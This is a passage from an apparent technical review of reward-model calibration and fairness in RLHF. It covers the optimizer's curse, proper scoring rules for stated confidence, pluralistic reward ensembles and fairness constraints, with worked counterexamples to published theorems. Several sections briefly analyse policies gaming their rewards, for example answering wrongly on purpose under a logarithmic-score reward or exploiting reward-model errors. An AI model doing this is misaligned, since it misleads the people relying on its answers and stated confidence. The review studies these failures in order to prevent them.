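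Even on familiar answers, an error at the top of the scale that barely affects the ECE can dominate after optimization. Suppose 0.1 percent of the reference policy's answers score 1.0 but are right only half the time. The rest score 0.5 and are also right half the time, so their scores are calibrated. The error at the top adds only 0.0005 to the ECE.

| Method | Share of answers with a score of 1.0 | Average overestimate |
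|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.0005 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.008 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 0.048 |
| Best-of-1000 | 63% | 0.32 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.1 | 13% | 0.065 |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.05 | 96% | 0.48 |

For a single prompt, best-of-N can make any score at most N times as common as it was. The average overestimate is therefore at most N times the calibration error, provided the developer computes that error score by score and not in wide bins. In this example, the bound for best-of-16 is 0.008, and the actual overestimate is almost that large. With a calibration error of 0.05, the bound reaches 1 at N = 20 and is uninformative from there on. For the KL-regularized optimum with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor N is replaced by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

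Binning can hide the error completely. Suppose another 2 percent of answers score 0.92 but are right 94.5 percent of the time. They fall in the same 0.9 to 1.0 bin as the overrated answers, and the two errors cancel exactly. Some researchers use bins with equal numbers of answers, which avoids noisy estimates from nearly empty bins, but with eleven such bins the overrated answers would change the top bin's average by only about 0.006. A developer who plans to optimize strongly would learn more by labelling a large sample of the highest-scoring answers.

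### The optimizer's curse

Scores can be right on average over all answers and still overstate the quality of the best-scoring ones. Suppose true quality has a standard normal distribution, and each score is the quality plus independent standard normal noise. The scores have no overall bias, yet the highest of 100 averages about 3.5, while the answer that earned it has an average quality of about 1.8. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this gap the optimizer's curse and also covers the related winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

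These scores are not calibrated, because answers with score s have an average quality of only s/2. Halving every score makes them calibrated. Best-of-100 still picks the same answer, but the score now correctly predicts a quality of 1.8.

Under a KL penalty, halving the scores also changes the policy. At β = 1, the optimum for the original, uncalibrated scores has an average score of 2, a true quality of 1 and a KL divergence of 1 nat. Its true value after the penalty is zero, no better than the reference policy's, because those scores moved it too far from the reference. With halved scores, the optimum has a true quality of 0.5 and a divergence of 0.25 nats, so its true value after the penalty is 0.25.

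Calibration can also change which answer ranks first when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 4 with a noise standard deviation of 2 implies an expected quality of 0.8. A score of 1.5 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 implies 1.2, so the answer with the lower score has the higher expected quality.

In the normal example, true quality keeps rising with N, though slowly. The expected maximum of N standard normal numbers is at most √(2 log N), a bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-N. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 raises true quality from 1.8 to 2.7, and the overestimate grows by the same amount. The optimizer's curse with equal, normally distributed noise therefore cannot explain runs in which true quality falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

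The curse also affects evaluation. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers from a management journal in which researchers used a predictive model to help choose a decision rule and reported how much the rule would improve outcomes. In all but two, the researchers also used a predictive model to estimate that improvement. To test this practice, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no rule could beat random assignment. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60 percent.

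Bastani and colleagues prove that such estimates can show arbitrarily large false gains even when the model is accurate and well calibrated and separate data are used to choose the rule and to evaluate it. Authors often cite these properties to defend their estimates. A model that is too simple, or that training pulls towards cautious estimates where data are scarce, has the same bias each time it is fitted. By the same argument, a second reward model trained on fresh comparisons can share the first one's errors, so a high score from it is weak evidence that the policy improved. Fresh human judgements of the policy's own answers avoid this problem. Reweighted old judgements also avoid it if the coverage factor of Tang and colleagues is small.

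### A calibrated reward during training

Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose study appeared in November 2026, measured whether a reward stays calibrated while a policy trains on it. Their reward model has 26 billion parameters and answers the question of whether a solution's final answer is correct. It answers twice, with the options in either order, and they average the two probabilities into one number p. The reward is

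r = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b).

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled solutions from four other language models and then kept them fixed. The fitted values turn a p of 0.9 into a reward of 0.85.

They used this reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with GRPO and β = 0.001. One comparison run used a judge built on the same underlying language model, with its verdict taken from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. Each run produced 25,600 on-policy solutions over 100 steps of 256, and they used an answer key to identify the correct ones.

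| Reward used for training | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE on the policy's answers | Average reward minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Judge reading option letters | 75.5% | 0.141 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% | 0.074 | −0.04 to −0.06 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The calibrated reward slightly underestimated the policy's accuracy throughout, and the gap did not widen. If the policy had been exploiting the reward model, the average reward would probably have risen relative to accuracy. An average can still hide overrated answers among those with the highest scores. In separate tests, before the adjustment with a and b, 87 percent of mathematics solutions given a probability above 0.9 were correct, compared with only 74 percent for code and 76 percent for graduate-level science questions.

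The reward became overconfident when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The average probability it assigned to an answer being correct was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. This is an example of the pooled-prompt failure, since a and b were fitted on problems of mixed difficulty. The share of wrong solutions that the reward classified as correct stayed at 9 to 10 percent during training, so the change of prompts is a better explanation than reward hacking. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting a and b on about 100 labelled hard problems.

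The study is too small to show that calibration persists under strong optimization. It covers one small policy, one subject and one run per reward, and 100 steps may not have moved the policy far from its starting point. The reward model is about 15 times as large as the policy and comes from the researchers' own company. The study also does not establish that better calibration produces a better policy, because the calibrated reward's lead of 1.3 points over the other judge could easily be noise (p = 0.16).

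Longer runs may need repeated calibration. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose improvements to other models, using the predicted gain as the reward. Between training segments, the method carries out some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and gives the reward model the real results. This checks the proposals for which selection makes the predicted gains least reliable, and the number of checks does not depend on how many proposals the policy generates during training.

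### Overconfidence after training

A perfectly calibrated reward model can make a calibrated policy overconfident. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the available evidence makes A correct with probability 0.7. The reference policy gives A 70 percent of the time, and the reward model scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.3. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum gives A 99.2 percent of the time. This is sensible if the aim is to maximize accuracy, but the policy's probability for A no longer matches the 70 percent chance that A is correct.

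Researchers measure a policy's confidence by the probability it gives to its answer, a percentage it states in words, or the agreement among repeated answers. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones does not depend on the stated percentage, so it does not reward the policy for stating an accurate one.

Ma and colleagues found that GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average confidence on competition problems from 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent and the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Their measure of overconfidence, which includes only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the formula they give, this measure can never exceed the ECE, so they must have calculated it differently. The ECE can fall just because the policy gets more answers right, even as its confidence in its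 remaining wrong answers rises.

Other papers also found that policies are overconfident after reinforcement learning, but they differ on how much of the overconfidence the training causes. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared methods on the same data and found good calibration after supervised fine-tuning and worse calibration after GRPO and DPO. In two of its tasks, the rejected answer in every DPO pair was empty, so those tasks are a poor test of DPO. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO gave about 3 percent higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning. Most of the GRPO model's confidence values were close to 1, but so were the starting model's.

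Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to cause miscalibration by rewarding a model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could be chance (p = 0.38). Before training, the model often corrected the planted answers, and a fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) may have limited the change.

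Human-preference rewards can add to overconfidence in another way. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) describes earlier work in which reward models for PPO favoured answers that sounded confident. It also describes two variants of PPO that correct for this. A policy trained on an uncorrected reward model can gain reward by sounding more confident.

Overconfidence matters most when people use stated confidence to decide which answers to check. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are especially overconfident when assessing their own answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, on one narrow task, the stated confidence of five of six frontier models carried no useful information about whether their answers were right.

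### Rewarding honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a reward for forecasts that is highest, on average, when the forecaster states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. If a policy states confidence c, it receives −(c − 1)² when its answer is right and −c² when it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average is

−(c − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is largest at c = p. The Brier score alone is a dangerous reward, however. An honest policy that is right half the time receives −0.25, but a policy that deliberately answers wrongly and states zero confidence receives 0.

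Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding 1 for a correct answer. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with accuracy, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. They prove that this works for any bounded proper scoring rule if the reward for correctness is large enough. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so it does not qualify. The table gives the average reward of an honest policy. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every row.

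| Reward | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a policy gains by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65 percent. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that such behaviour does arise on practical datasets, for some of the questions. They also characterize the rewards that rule it out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. No policy can gain from deliberate mistakes or dishonest confidence if

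f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0

at every c, and a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

These rewards can be interpreted as average scores over many quizzes. Each quiz has a threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The reward of Damani and colleagues equals the average score of a policy that answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, where t is drawn at random with density 2(1 − t). Tan and colleagues show that other ways of weighting the thresholds make the policy lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence when training falls short of the optimum.

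Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other tasks.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
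| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, the policy's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The theorem that a scoring rule makes honesty optimal covers only the questions used in training.

Accuracy fell more when Ma and colleagues applied the same reward to an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on their five mathematics benchmarks was 56.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for GRPO. They attribute the loss to conflicting gradients. If the policy is overconfident and its confident answers tend to be right, a step that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, which worsens calibration. Their method, DCPO, gives separate rewards to the tokens of the solution and the tokens that state the confidence.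 It reached 60.8 percent accuracy with an ECE of 0.128.

Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO does not use a proper scoring rule. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the accuracy of the group of answers with the correctness of the individual answer. Suppose the two parts have equal weight and six out of eight answers are right. The target is then 0.875 for right answers and 0.375 for wrong ones. A policy that can't tell right answers from wrong ones does best by stating 0.875 every time, although its accuracy is 0.75. The reward therefore does not guarantee the low error measured in experiments.

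Policies may also fail to learn calibrated confidence because they rarely state some confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that models initially tend to state a few high values. If a policy almost never states 40 percent, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it for doing so. The paper proposes supervised training on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning, with targets from the model's own success rates.

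Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, measure a model's confidence by how much its repeated answers agree. They don't use the percentages a model states, because it often gives different ones for answers with the same meaning. During training, a right answer earns extra reward for agreeing with the others in its group, and a wrong answer earns extra for differing from them. Averaged over four question sets, this method lowered a Llama model's ECE from 0.173 to 0.108, while training for correctness alone raised it to 0.186. Accuracy on the training task was 27.0 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for the correctness reward.

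When the possible answers form a short list, the policy's probabilities can serve as the forecast. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme that samples one option and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not, minus the policy's probability for that option. The expected gradient is exactly half the gradient that reduces the Brier score, so training pushes the probabilities towards calibration rather than certainty.

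### Ensembles that reproduce disagreement

For many requests, no answer is correct, and people disagree. If 60 percent prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B, a policy trained with a small β will almost always answer A, even if the reward model has the right margin. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single reward model with a weighted set. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers A and B, the total weight of the reward models that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model and can pick one of the policies at random for each request, in proportion to the weights.

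When there are only two possible answers, the calibration carries through to this mixture under strong optimization. Each policy gives the answer its own reward model prefers, so users see A 60 percent of the time. Unlike group-level fairness constraints, the method needs no information about group membership.

With three answers, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings of A, B and C. They split evenly on every pair of answers, and each answer is the favourite of a third of them. Two equally weighted reward models, one with the ranking A, B, C and the other with C, B, A, also split evenly on every pair, so they are perfectly pairwise calibrated. Under strong optimization, though, their policies give only A and C. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons cannot be used to determine how often each answer is people's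 first choice.

Approximate calibration does not need many reward models. If a developer could train k reward models, each copying the preferences of one randomly chosen person, the expected squared error for any pair would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 models. Halpern and colleagues prove that there is always a set of reward models with a squared error of ε whose size is proportional to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

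They also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views without losing too much calibration, but the result is weak where people often disagree. In one of their datasets, an average of 26 percent of people took the minority side, so every reward model disagrees with at least about that share. The theorem is therefore useful only where it allows a squared error above 0.12 after removal, or a typical error of 35 percentage points.

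In their experiments, Halpern and colleagues trained a first reward model on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side could. The gains levelled off at around six models. To check that the reward models differed, they used each one to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, as a stand-in for training separate policies. The calibration guarantee holds only on average over pairs of answers from the reference policy.

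## Fairness constraints

Unlike pairwise calibration, a fairness constraint requires knowing which demographic groups people belong to. The developer sorts the comparisons into groups, for example by gender, and requires the reward model to treat the groups alike on average. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) reports statistically significant group unfairness in every reward model tested.

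In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under fairness constraints and state a theorem that the fairness carries through to the trained policy. Their proof depends on a step that fails even with two groups and two possible answers.

### Three criteria for a reward model

For each comparison, let p be the probability the reward model gives to the answer the person chose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, p = σ(margin). Choi and colleagues sort the comparisons by a sensitive attribute, such as gender, which should not affect the result. They also allow an unrestricted attribute, which may affect it. For example, an educational chatbot's advice could reasonably depend on a user's age.

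| Criterion | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of p over all comparisons |
| Equalized odds | The average of p where the reward model ranks the pair correctly, and separately where it ranks the pair wrongly |
| Counterfactual fairness, in Choi and colleagues' sense | The average of p among comparisons with the same unrestricted attribute |

The violation of demographic parity is the largest difference in average p between any two groups. If p averages 0.75 for women and 0.70 for men, the violation is 0.05.

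These criteria differ from the usual ones with the same names. Ordinary demographic parity compares how often groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan. Here the favourable outcome is that the reward model agrees with the person, so the criterion is closer to equal accuracy. A reward model that scores all answers equally has p = 0.5 everywhere and so satisfies the criterion exactly.

Equalized odds normally compares people with the same true label, such as applicants who are all qualified. Choi and colleagues instead compare pairs according to whether the reward model ranked them correctly. Suppose p is 0.8 on every correctly ranked pair and 0.3 on every other pair, in both groups. Their criterion then holds exactly, even if the reward model ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly for one group and 60 percent for the other.

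Counterfactual fairness originally concerned a single person. It requires the prediction for an individual to have the same distribution as it would have if that individual had belonged to another group, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. Choi and colleagues instead compare averages over different people who share an attribute, so a reward model can satisfy their version and still change its scores when the same user mentions being a woman.

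All three criteria equalize only averages. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) calls equality of average scores "weak demographic parity" and equality of the whole score distribution "strong demographic parity". The difference matters once a policy is trained on the scores.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "reward fairness" in an unrelated sense in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*. They treat rewards as a resource to share among kinds of data, such as long and short answers. One of their measures, Jain's index, is highest when all margins are equal. They note that fairness in language models usually refers to social bias instead.

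### What a fair policy would be

A policy does not give preference probabilities, so someone has to choose which of its properties should match the reward model's. Choi and colleagues write Δ(π) for a policy's largest disparity between groups in the probability of some event, but they do not specify which event.

One candidate is the rate at which the policy gives the answer that a group's members prefer. Another is the average quality of the answers each group receives. Demir and colleagues propose a third, counterfactual invariance. It requires the policy's conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone to have approximately the same distribution for two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. The wording may differ, since a change of pronoun does no harm. They apply the requirement only where the detail is irrelevant to the task, because some medical questions, for example,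 have different correct answers for men and women.

Invariance to group membership can conflict with giving each group its preferred answers equally often. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another prefer the same answer. A policy that gives this answer to everyone is invariant, but people in the first group get their preferred answer twice as often as people in the second.

The first candidate is the closest counterpart of demographic parity in p, so the examples below compare how often the policy gives each group's preferred answer.

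### Constrained training and its certificate

Choi and colleagues' method, FARO, adds a penalty for each fairness violation to the usual reward-training loss. It adjusts the size of the penalties during training:

1. Train a reward model with the current penalties until the loss almost stops improving.
2. Measure the difference between each group and a reference group. Raise the penalty wherever the difference exceeds its tolerance and lower it elsewhere, keeping every penalty weight between 0 and R.
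3. Repeat for T rounds and average the weights of the T reward models.

Comparing every group with one reference group keeps the number of constraints manageable. Nine groups, such as three genders combined with three kinds of employment, then need 16 one-sided constraints for demographic parity. But two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference group can still differ from each other by 0.10.

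The certificate states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the violation exceeds the tolerance by at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n_min)).

The first term, ρ, is the error from stopping each round of reward training early. The second comes from adjusting the penalties for only T rounds, and the tilde means the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. More computation reduces both terms. The third is sampling error, which depends on n_min, the number of comparisons in the smallest group.

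The proof assumes that the constraints are convex functions of the weights, so that averaging the T reward models cannot increase the violation. But p is a sigmoid of the margin, and a sigmoid is not convex. The assumption therefore fails even for a weighted sum of frozen features, the kind of reward model that Cho and Sun use. The problem is worse for neural networks, because FARO starts every round from new random weights, and the average of separately trained networks usually performs poorly.

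A developer can avoid these assumptions by measuring the finished reward model on fresh comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons from each of two groups, the measured difference in average p is within 0.06 of the true one with 95 percent confidence. With 100 from each, it is only within 0.19, so fairness remains hard to certify for small groups.

### Why a fairer reward can give a less fair policy

The transfer theorem compares two policies with the same reference policy and the same β. One is trained on the constrained reward, and the other on an ordinary reward fitted to the same data. According to the theorem,

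Δ(policy from the constrained reward) ≤ Δ(policy from the ordinary reward) + ε,

where ε is the sum of the certificate's first two terms.

Choi and colleagues' proof does not support their conclusion that a policy's disparity between groups rises with the reward model's disparity. The proof starts from the fact that, on a single prompt, the KL-regularized optimal policy favours the better-scored answer more strongly when the reward margin is larger, but group disparities are differences between averages over many prompts.

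Suppose every prompt has two answers and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. The trained policy then gives the preferred answer with probability p = σ(margin/β). In group A, the margin is 1 on every prompt. In group B, it is 5 on half the prompts and −0.125 on the rest. With β = 1, p averages 0.731 in both groups, so demographic parity holds. A second reward, shown in the last column of the table, has a margin of 2 throughout group A and 1 throughout group B, and it violates parity by 0.15.

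| β | Preferred answer given, group A | Preferred answer given, group B | Gap | Gap under the second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.560 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.719 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.389 | 0.00005 |

At β = 1, the policy's probabilities equal the reward model's, so parity carries over exactly. At β = 0.1, the reward that satisfies parity produces a gap of 39 points, while the reward that violates it produces almost none. Lowering β strengthens optimization, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. Where the margin is 5, the probability was already close to 1 and can rise only slightly. Where the margin is −0.125, the probability falls from 0.47 to 0.22.

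The direction of the gap also changes with β. Under weak optimization, the policy's rates depend mainly on the average margin, which is higher in group B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds a similar reversal for policies that agree with users too readily. The difference in average reward determines whether weak optimization increases agreement, but unusual rewards at the top of the distribution can reverse the effect under strong optimization.

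The example also contradicts Choi and colleagues' statement, in the proof of the certificate, that differences in average p are an upper bound on differences in which answers the reward model ranks first. Here the averages are equal, but the reward model ranks the preferred answer first on all of group A's prompts and only half of group B's.

The example shows that disparity in the policy does not always rise with disparity in the reward. It does not settle the case that the theorem covers, where both rewards are fitted to the same data. To examine that case, suppose the two groups are equally large, comparisons are unlimited, and the reward model can fit each prompt separately. In group A, 70 percent of people prefer the more popular answer on every prompt. In group B, 99 percent prefer it on half the prompts and 52 percent on the other half.

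| | Ordinary reward, p for the popular answer | Constrained reward, p for the popular answer | Ordinary policy, β = 0.1 | Constrained policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group B, clear preference | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group B, near tie | 0.52 | 0.507 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The ordinary reward model gives people's recorded choices an average probability of 0.58 in group A and 0.74 in group B. The constraint brings both averages to 0.62, mostly by lowering group B's margins. This makes near ties closer, and at β = 0.1 the policy is sensitive to that small change. The gap grows from 15 to 22 points between the groups in how often the policy gives the popular answer.

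With this measure of policy disparity, the theorem fails even for two rewards fitted perfectly to the same data. The example does not contradict the theorem if disparity is instead measured by how often the policy's answer matches a person's recorded choice, because the gap then shrinks slightly, from 0.049 to 0.046. The theorem therefore cannot be right for every reasonable definition of Δ(π), and Choi and colleagues do not restrict it to a particular definition.

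The reference policy can also cause a disparity. Suppose it gives the preferred answer 90 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent in group B. A reward that scores all answers equally satisfies demographic parity but leaves the 40-point gap unchanged. The reward with margins of 2 and 1 violates parity but nearly closes the gap at β = 0.1.

### Fairness under composition

The same problem arises outside language models whenever one fair component feeds into another step. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example with two groups of applicants. In one group, everyone has medium qualifications and a 75 percent chance of acceptance. In the other, half have low qualifications and a 50 percent chance, and half have high qualifications and are certain to get in. Both groups average 75 percent. If everyone applies twice, the chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75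 percent in the first group but averages 87.5 percent in the second.

Best-of-2 with a perfect reward model produces exactly these numbers, because it returns a good answer if at least one of its two draws is good. If the reference policy gives good answers at the rates in the example, the two groups have equal average quality before selection but differ by 6.25 points after it. With more draws, the gap shrinks again because both groups approach 100 percent.

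Dwork and Ilvento observe that no two people's chances in this example end up further apart than they started. They mainly study individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances, and it still holds after the second application. Group parity fails even though everyone's chances have become more alike.

Competition between fair components can also create unfairness. Suppose an employer would show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5, but a shop that sells household goods outbids the employer 80 percent of the time for one of them and 20 percent of the time for the other. The two people then see the job advertisement with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. Adding up the scores of several reward models can have a similar effect. If a fair reward has a margin of 1 in both groups, but a second reward for brevity has a margin of 0 in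 group A and −2 in group B, the total margin in group B is −1. At β = 0.1, the policy almost never gives group B its preferred answer.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately is not enough to tell whether a whole system is fair. The rewards in the previous examples show how such tests can lead someone to call an unfair system fair or a fair system unfair.

A stronger constraint on the reward model would help. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) study classifiers that decide by comparing a score with a threshold. Parity at one threshold does not imply parity at another, so they require the scores to have the same distribution in every group, which gives parity at all thresholds. A policy with a very small β behaves much like such a classifier with its threshold at a margin of zero.

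If the margins have the same distribution in groups A and B and the reference odds are even, the two-answer policy gives both groups their preferred answer equally often at every β, so strong demographic parity carries through unchanged. If the reference odds are not even, the joint distribution of odds and margins must be the same in both groups.

Jiang and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that values in one must move to produce the other. If the two groups' margin distributions match only approximately, with a distance of w between them, the policy's rates for the groups differ by at most w/(4β), because σ(margin/β) has a slope of at most 1/(4β). For w = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 25 percentage points. The actual gap can come close to this limit: margins of 0.05 in one group and −0.05 in the other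 give a gap of 24.5 points. For the same w and β = 0.01, the limit is useless because it exceeds 100 points, the largest gap possible.

Averages also hide opposite tendencies in real reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested whether reward models prefer stereotypical or anti-stereotypical continuations of short texts. Skywork-8B, a popular model, preferred the anti-stereotypical continuation 49 percent of the time, which looks almost neutral. By topic, the share was 36 percent for gender, 42 percent for profession, 57 percent for race and 60 percent for religion. They did not train policies on these models, but a policy trained on Skywork-8B could learn the gender stereotypes despite the balanced average.

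Avoiding stereotypes can also make a reward model less sensitive to context. InternLM2-7B had the strongest overall preference for anti-stereotypical text among the five models studied closely. It ranked an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56 percent of pairs. That preference disappeared with a more explicit instruction, so the result partly reflects how the researchers posed the task.

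### The drift bound

Choi and colleagues also give a bound that does not rely on the transfer theorem:

Δ(πᵦ) ≤ Δ(π₀) + √(2 KL(πᵦ ‖ π₀)).

Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any event's probability under two distributions to √(KL/2). In the worst case, one group's rate rises by this amount and another's falls by the same amount, so the gap between their rates changes by √(2 KL).

The reward does not appear in the bound, so the bound is the same for a fair reward and a deliberately discriminatory one. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, the bound allows the disparity to grow by 20 points. At 0.5 nats, it allows growth of 100 points, the largest disparity possible, so it excludes no disparity at or above that divergence. In the example with margins of 1, 5 and −0.125, the divergence at β = 0.1 is already about 0.56 nats if the groups are equally large.

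The bound can fail for small groups even when the divergence is low. The proof uses the average KL divergence over all prompts, in which a small group has little weight. Suppose group B makes up 1 percent of prompts, and training raises the policy's rate for that group from 50 to 100 percent while leaving everyone else's at 50 percent. The average divergence is 0.007 nats, so the formula allows a disparity of 12 points, but the actual disparity is 50. To repair the bound, a developer would have to compute the divergence separately for each group.

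### Tests by scoring and reranking

Choi and colleagues trained their reward models on PRISM, a collection of human comparisons with demographic information. They started from three small instruction-tuned language models and tested one fairness criterion at a time.

The first test used BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark about social stereotypes. Its ambiguous questions do not give enough information to identify a person, so the right answer is that the answer cannot be determined. The reward model scored the options, and the option with the highest score counted as its answer. A bias score of zero means that wrong answers lean neither towards nor against the stereotype.

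The second test used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of people. The language model wrote ten responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier scored its toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity with this reranking divided by the average without it.

| | Starting model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
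| BBQ bias, Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| BBQ bias, Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| BBQ bias, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |
| BBQ accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | 63.9% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| BBQ accuracy, Phi-3-Mini | 42.1% | 46.6% | 44.0% | 45.9% |
| BBQ accuracy, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 59.0% | 59.2% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Toxicity ratio, Gemma-2-2B | 0.712 | 0.462 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
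| Toxicity ratio, Phi-3-Mini | 1.007 | 0.947 | 0.925 | 0.995 |
| Toxicity ratio, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.945 | 0.906 | 0.911 | 0.935 |

Bias on ambiguous questions fell in all nine cases, and accuracy changed little except for Phi-3-Mini, where it rose. On questions with a clear answer, the bias scores of Gemma and Qwen moved slightly further from zero. The effect of the choice of constraint was also hard to predict. For Gemma, equalized odds reduced toxicity the most but BBQ bias the least.

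These results do not test the transfer theorem because they include no reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint. Some or all of the improvement could come from training on PRISM. The toxicity baseline is also unclear. A model without reranking would have a ratio of exactly 1, and Choi and colleagues do not explain how the starting model for Gemma reached 0.712.

The second test picked the best of ten responses, which is best-of-N with N = 10, so it concerns a policy in the broad sense. Neither test trained a policy's weights against the finished reward model.

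*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) applies a fairness reward model at inference time. The method samples several chains of reasoning and gives more weight to those the reward model scores highly. When a language model judged online comments about religion, the method reduced the equalized-odds gap by more than 10 points and raised accuracy by about 4. The gap had started above 60 points, so it remained large.

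### Bias in fully trained policies

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained policies without a parity constraint. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with PPO and GRPO against a reward model that scores how biased a text is, and with DPO on matching pairs of good and bad answers. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure the toxicity of open-ended text.

| | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
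|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
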